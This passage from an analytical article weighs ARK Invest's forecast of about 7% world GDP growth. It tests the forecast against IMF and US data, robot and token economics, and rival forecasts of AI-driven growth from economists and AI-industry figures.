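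Half of the gain depends on people taking on more paid work. In its 2024 estimate of the market for household robots, ARK Invest assumed that people worldwide do an average of 2.3 hours of unpaid work a day. If American couples do about that much per person, spending half of that time in a job would add roughly eight hours to each partner's paid work a week. Employers would have to want all those extra hours at current wages while robots and AI took over many existing jobs. As for the time that robotaxis would free from driving, Winton thinks passengers will "likely" spend it watching Netflix.

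The $20,000 a year is also questionable. It is what ARK thinks a household would be willing to pay, and it implies a price of $100,000 over five years. But Krasnova reports for the news site Oninvest that ARK expects a robot like Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, to eventually cost only $20,000 to $25,000. Competition between manufacturers would push the price towards that cost. Buyers would then keep most of the difference as consumer surplus, which GDP does not include.

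The table shows how much these two assumptions matter. It puts American GDP at $30 trillion, uses the middle of the lower price range, and, like ARK, does not subtract the $2,600 that GDP already records.

| Case | Recorded per home | Total for 72 million homes | Added to US growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARK's assumptions | $62,000 | $4.4 trillion | 2.8 points |
| Robot costs $22,500 | $46,000 | $3.3 trillion | 2.1 points |
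| No extra paid work | $31,000 | $2.2 trillion | 1.4 points |
| Both changes | $15,000 | $1.1 trillion | 0.7 points |

Averaged over the whole world economy, even ARK's own case would add only 0.7 points to growth, and the case in the last row would add less than 0.2. Other countries could add more if they bought robots too, but labour is cheaper in most of them. ARK's 2024 estimate uses a world average wage of about $10.75 an hour and values free time at half of that. On those figures, a couple's unpaid work is worth about $9,000 a year. A $22,500 robot with yearly running costs of $3,600 would cost them about $8,100 a year in total, so they would have little reason to buy one.

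Manufacturers would also have to make 72 million robots in five years for the United States alone. That averages 14.4 million a year, close to the number of cars Americans buy. Production would start low, and if it doubled every year, factories would make 2.3 million robots in the first year and 37 million in the fifth. Tesla is converting a car line at its Fremont factory to make Optimus, according to a 2026 ARK Invest newsletter, but making 72 million robots in five years would take the equivalent of a whole car industry.

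The timing is a bigger problem for the forecast. The 2026 edition suggests that Optimus could reach human-level performance by around 2030, and Winton expects the wave of investment in humanoids in the 2030s. The five years of rapid adoption would therefore start at about the time ARK's forecast period ends. Household robots can supply very little of the missing 2.3 points by 2030, although they show how a technology could raise GDP.

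### What GDP misses

When people start paying for work they used to do themselves, GDP rises by more than living standards do. Suppose two neighbours cook their own dinners, then start paying each other $20 a night to cook. GDP goes up by $40 a night, although they eat the same food and do the same amount of cooking. A robot is more useful than this arrangement, because it frees time and does jobs that nobody did before. But much of what the household would now pay for is cleaning and repair that its members already did, so a rise in recorded output from $2,600 to $62,000 greatly exaggerates the benefit.

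GDP can also understate progress. ARK's 2023 edition gives the example of a household that replaces cable television with cheaper streaming services. The household spends less, which lowers GDP, even if it prefers the new programmes. In Keeney's estimate, fewer road accidents reduce world GDP by $1 trillion because hospitals and repair shops have less work.

ARK warned in its February 2024 newsletter that official figures might not capture the effects of AI software, blockchains and multiomics. That may well prove true, but ARK's forecast is for real GDP, so benefits that GDP leaves out cannot count towards the 7.3%. If growth stays ordinary, appealing to those benefits would make the forecast impossible to disprove.

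GDP leaves out some of the AI boom because of an accounting gap. American investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023 to about $400 billion a year. Most of the equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) found that they subtract too much. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, has them made abroad and sells them there to server makers. When the servers enter the country, their import value includes Nvidia's design work, which was never counted as an export.

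Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that this lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. Taiwan, where much of the manufacturing happens, does not count Nvidia's share either, so it is missing from world GDP too. Correcting the error would now add less than 0.1 points to world growth. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at their recent pace, the American gap would approach two points by the end of 2028.

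### From robots to AI investment

ARK's forecast depended almost entirely on robots and robotaxis in early 2024. By 2026, ARK emphasised investment, especially in data centres and AI software, and had moved the expected contribution from humanoid robots to the 2030s. In an August 2026 interview on Schwab Network, *AI, Robotaxis, NVDA, AMD and the Trillion-Dollar Demand Boom Ahead*, Winton discussed AI as a macroeconomic force that drives investment in data centres, cloud services and chips.

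The forecast itself hardly changed, even though the main contributors to it changed a lot. ARK probably took the figure mainly from the historical curve and used the technologies to explain how the world economy might get there. If it had added up the effects of individual technologies, the total would probably have changed too.

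## Growth so far, rival forecasts and the reception

Almost three of the seven years in ARK's 2024 forecast have passed, and the world economy has grown at about its usual pace. The IMF's July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) puts world growth at 3.5% in both 2024 and 2025. In October the IMF forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

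### The growth ARK now needs

Growth of 7% a year, the minimum in the 2024 edition, would multiply world output by 1.606 over the seven years from 2024 to 2030. Growth of 3.5% in 2024, 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026 multiplies it by 1.104. To reach 1.606 by 2030, output would have to grow by a further factor of 1.454 over the last four years, an average of 9.8% a year.

To meet the 2026 edition's forecast, later growth has to make up for only one year of ordinary growth. The last column of the table assumes 3.4% growth in 2027, the IMF's July forecast.

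| Edition | Forecast average | Needed in 2027–2030 | Needed in 2028–2030 after 3.4% in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7% over 2024–2030 | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| 2026 | 7.3% over 2026–2030 | 8.4% | 10.1% |

The IMF's headline figures weight each country by what its money buys at home, which gives fast-growing China and India a large share. At market exchange rates, the world economy grew 2.9% in both 2024 and 2025, and the July forecast for 2026 was 2.4%. On that measure, growth would have to be 10.3% a year from 2027 to meet the 2024 edition's forecast, and 8.6% to meet the 2026 edition's. ARK compares its forecast with the headline figure, so the table is a fairer test than these market-rate figures.

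Growth is unlikely to jump from 3.1% to 8.4% in a single year. If it rose by equal steps instead, meeting the 2026 edition's forecast would require growth of 5.2% in 2027, 7.3% in 2028, 9.5% in 2029 and 11.6% in 2030. Unless growth surges almost immediately, reaching Winton's average now requires double-digit world growth by the end of the decade.

The war in the Middle East, which has disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, explains only a small part of the shortfall. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) cut the growth forecast for 2026 by only 0.2 points from the 3.3% forecast in January, before the war.

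AI has already lifted growth sharply in a few countries. South Korea grew at an annual rate of 7.5% in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of exports of chips and other AI hardware. The IMF had expected 1.8%. Growth in the four largest net exporters of such hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) beat the forecast by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. World growth that quarter was 3.0%, compared with a forecast of 2.7%, because the four economies are too small to raise it much.

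### The American upturn

American growth figures are more favourable to ARK. When Tiarsmith contrasted Wood's August post about double-digit growth with the official data, second-quarter growth stood at only 1.5%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) release *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives a revised figure of 2.2% for the second quarter and 4.3% for the third. These rates are annualised. Output rose by about 1.1% in the third quarter, a pace that would produce 4.3% growth over a year.

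In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the latest upward revision to U.S. growth to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI buildout and software. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at a 5.8% rate.

One strong quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. American growth also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025, then dropped to 0.2% by the end of that year. The economist Menzie Chinn expects another slowdown and, in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026), cites an estimate of 2.9% for the current quarter. Even if American growth stayed at 4.3%, the two points above the IMF's forecast for the year would add only about half a point to world growth at market exchange rates.

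### What the IMF assumes about AI

ARK argues that consensus forecasts assume new technology changes nothing. This is about half right for the IMF. Its July forecast assumes that the AI boom will moderate and that there will be "no exogenous boost to productivity growth". In April the IMF expected strong American productivity growth to fade to historical norms and world growth to settle at about 3.2% in the medium term.

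The IMF leaves a large productivity gain from AI out of its central forecast but lists one among the things that could push growth higher. Its 3% growth forecast is therefore poor evidence against ARK's view of what AI can eventually do.

The IMF does count companies' spending on AI, though, and credits it with offsetting much of the damage from the war. Its cautious assumption has also worked well so far. In October 2025 it forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, and a year later, after an oil shock and a surge in AI investment, its forecast was unchanged.

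### Other forecasts of growth with AI

Forecasts that try to include AI differ enormously. In a *Financial Times* column, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) cites the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years. Moneywise describes several scenarios from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. In one, a "reasonable" effect of AI raises American growth per person from 1.9% to 2.1%. Two more extreme scenarios involve a singularity, which goes well in one and badly in the other.

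The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas give a figure much higher than that, but lower than ARK's. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth of 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they describe the uncertainty as enormous and say they are not making a forecast. They are writing about advanced economies, and they challenge the idea of double-digit growth rather than ARK's forecast.

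The predictions they dispute come mostly from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. His phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling takes, and at ARK's 7.3% it would take about ten years. Anthropic's own economic model mostly projects lower growth than its staff do, with only the "extreme" one of its three scenarios reaching double digits.

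At the high end, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations in which growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks.

| Source | Economy | Period | Kind of claim | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moneywise, on the Dallas Fed | United States, per person | To 2050 | Scenario | 2.1% |
| IMF | World | Medium term | Forecast | About 3.2% |
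| Moll and Imas | Advanced economies | Next 10–15 years | Baseline | 4–5% |
| ARK | World | 2026–2030 | Forecast | 7.3% |
| Amodei | Not stated | Not stated | Possibility | 10–15% |
| Epoch AI | Simulated economy | Once AI does 30% of tasks | Scenario | Over 20% |

ARK's forecast is less moderate than it looks in this table, because the forecasts cover different places and periods. Rich countries have about 40% of the weight in the IMF's world average. If they grew by 4.5%, in line with Moll and Imas, and the rest of the world grew by the 4.4% that the IMF expects in 2027, world growth would be about 4.4%. To bring it to 7.3%, the poorer countries would have to grow by about 9% a year, and they have much less of the capital and computing power behind the boom.

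Epoch AI's result also depends on how far the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Its model sets this with a "substitution parameter", which is -0.65 by default. As a simplified calculation with that value, suppose that AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, and that everyone who used to do them moved to the remaining 70%. Output would rise to 0.7 to the power of 1/(-0.65), divided by 0.7, or about 2.5 times its old level. That is enough for 13 years of growth at 7.3%. On paper, the potential gain is therefore big enough for ARK's forecast, but the calculation doesn't show whether the world can automate that much work within four years.

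Moll has bet on slower growth. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose $240,000 if American real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise they win $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump would not qualify. At those stakes, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such a year is one in five, so its backers need not think it likely. The bet can't test ARK's forecast, because Moll would win even if world growth averaged 7.3%.

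### The five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Like Davidson, Moll and Imas accept that growth could explode in theory once machines can replace workers, because extra machines would no longer run short of people to use them. A modified version of a standard textbook model is enough to produce this result. They argue that getting from the model to the real economy takes five further assumptions, all of which must hold. Growth of 7% needs most of them too:

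1. **Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.** ARK needs speed even more than the forecasters whom Moll and Imas criticise, because its forecast runs only to 2030.
2. **People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.** ARK needs this as well, since an industry's weight in GDP growth depends on its share of spending.
3. **Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** ARK relies on this for 1.9 of its 4.2 extra points. The IMF warns that companies could cut AI investment abruptly if profits disappoint.
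4. **AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy economic value.** This matters at any growth rate. An attack that cost 1% of a year's output would take about a point off that year's growth.
5. **AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.** ARK's cases for robotaxis and household robots do not need this, because they work through investment, fares and paid work. Its historical argument probably does, since the feedback loop in Davidson's account runs through research.

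The assumption about spending is the least intuitive. Drawing on the work of the economist William Baumol, Harford explains that when one part of the economy becomes far more productive, its products get cheap and people spend their money elsewhere. This happened with farming, manufacturing and calculation, and spending moved to healthcare, education and restaurant meals. Harford notes that another doubling of farm productivity tomorrow would barely affect GDP.

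Suppose AI raises output by 30% a year in industries with 20% of all spending, while everything else grows by 2%. The economy then grows by 7.6% a year. If falling prices reduce those industries' share of spending to 5%, the economy grows by only 3.4%, even though their output still rises by 30%. For growth to stay high, AI has to keep spreading into new industries faster than the old ones shrink as a share of spending.

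Forecasting 7% growth rather than 10% doesn't protect ARK much from Moll and Imas's criticism. After a slow start, reaching ARK's five-year average would take growth above 11% in 2030 if the rise is steady, and that would require much the same conditions as the forecasts they reject. Moll and Imas also suggest a check that anyone can apply: ask how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, while 7.3% a year would make the world economy almost three times as large.

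### From tokens to output

Wood's other reply to doubters is the 25-fold rise in tokens, which she thinks her clients fail to grasp. What buyers spend on tokens is the number of tokens times the price of each, so the effect of a 25-fold rise depends on how far the price falls:

- If the price falls by 90%, spending rises 2.5-fold.
- If the price falls by 96%, spending stays the same.
- If the price falls by 99%, spending drops by three-quarters.

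ARK's figures cover this whole range. Besides the fall of more than 90%, Tiarsmith cites falls of up to 99% a year on some benchmarks from ARK's 2026 outlook.

Spending understates the benefit because existing buyers gain when the price drops. A demand curve gives a rough estimate of the gain. If use rises 25-fold when the price falls to a tenth, spending rises 2.5-fold. The elasticity of demand is then ln 25 / ln 10, or about 1.4, so each 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.4%. If the elasticity is constant, buyers gain (2.5 - 1) / (1.4 - 1), or about 3.8 times what they spent at the start.

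OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $29 billion in 2025, less than 0.03% of world output. Multiplying that share by 3.8 gives an estimate that a 25-fold rise in tokens adds about 0.1 percentage points to world growth. If the whole industry had four times the revenue, the estimate would be 0.4 points. For the rise to add four points, buyers would have to be spending about 1% of world output on tokens, more than $1 trillion, before it began.

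The estimate could be too low because it ignores improvements in the models, which make each token worth more. It could also be too high, because models that reason at length use many more tokens for the same task, and because some of the gain to consumers is not counted in GDP.

Wood's argument gets stronger if token use and spending keep multiplying. Starting from $29 billion, spending that grew 2.5-fold every year would pass $1 trillion after about four years, around 2029. Tokens could then add several points to growth in 2030. That would fit Wood's version of the forecast, in which growth reaches 7% by 2030, but it would come too late for Winton's five-year average. This projection also assumes that buyers will keep finding valuable uses for 25 times as many tokens each year, and one year's count is not enough evidence for that.

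### Musk, the press and economists

Musk's "You are right" is the most prominent endorsement the growth forecast has received. Wood's post drew 1.1 million views, by Tiarsmith's count. Musk is not a neutral judge, because ARK expects so much of his companies. He also endorsed Douglas's post about economic doublings, which suggests he is enthusiastic about fast growth in general and may not have examined ARK's numbers.

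Press coverage has been less favorable. Tiarsmith says the gap between Wood's projections and the official data raises serious questions, and points out that both growth and inflation were far from what ARK assumed. The criticism about growth has weakened since August, now that BEA has revised its second-quarter figure and reported a strong third quarter, but the criticism about inflation has held up.

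Harford, an economist by training, cites ARK's 7% as an example of how far apart the forecasts are. He remarks that anyone who wants press coverage should choose a big number. He doesn't go through ARK's calculations, and his doubts apply to fast growth in general. China, Japan and South Korea all had long periods of growth near 7% while catching up with richer countries, but growth that fast would be new for the richest economies.

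He also offers a historical parallel that is awkward for ARK. American growth slumped after 1970, although an economist in the late 1960s might have sounded sensible predicting that growth in the leading economies would double. At that time, world population growth was near its peak, university education was expanding and engineers had begun to use computers to design better computers.

Harford takes another reason for caution from an essay by the economist Luis Garicano. A failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and many products are likewise only as good as their weakest part. A self-driving car that very occasionally mistakes a pedestrian for blowing rubbish can't replace drivers. This mainly affects the timing of ARK's forecast, because robotaxis and robots that are almost good enough add little to output until engineers fix the last faults.

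### ARK's interest and its record

ARK has a financial interest in optimism because its fees grow when investors buy its funds and when the shares in them rise. Wood's August comments were partly about which shares to buy. She described AI as a dividing line for investors, with revenue at the leading AI laboratories growing five- to tenfold while companies without AI face rising capital costs. ARK therefore has little reason to publish a cautious growth forecast, though this doesn't make its forecast wrong. Amodei and Musk have a similar interest in optimism.

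ARK's best-known success is Tesla. In 2018 Wood forecast that its shares would reach $4,000 within five years, and they reached that price, adjusted for a share split, in January 2021. ARK then forecast $3,000 by 2025, equivalent to $1,000 after another split, but the shares ended that year at about $450. ARK's record on technologies is similarly mixed. Winton recognised neural networks as a potential general purpose technology in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, but he scored blockchain higher.

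Wood's growth forecast for 2026 is a better test of skill in forecasting GDP than share prices, which are weak evidence of it. In January 2026, she expected American real growth to surge toward 5% that year. Growth was 2.1% in the first quarter, as first reported, 2.2% in the second and 4.3% in the third, so she was too optimistic about the year as a whole but right that growth would pick up.

She was wrong about inflation. She expected it to be between -2% and +1% over the next few years, but consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, according to Brown. Expensive oil explains only part of the miss, because prices excluding food and energy rose by 3.3%. Nominal growth was 6.2% in the third quarter, within her range of 6% to 8%, but with more inflation and less real growth than she had forecast.
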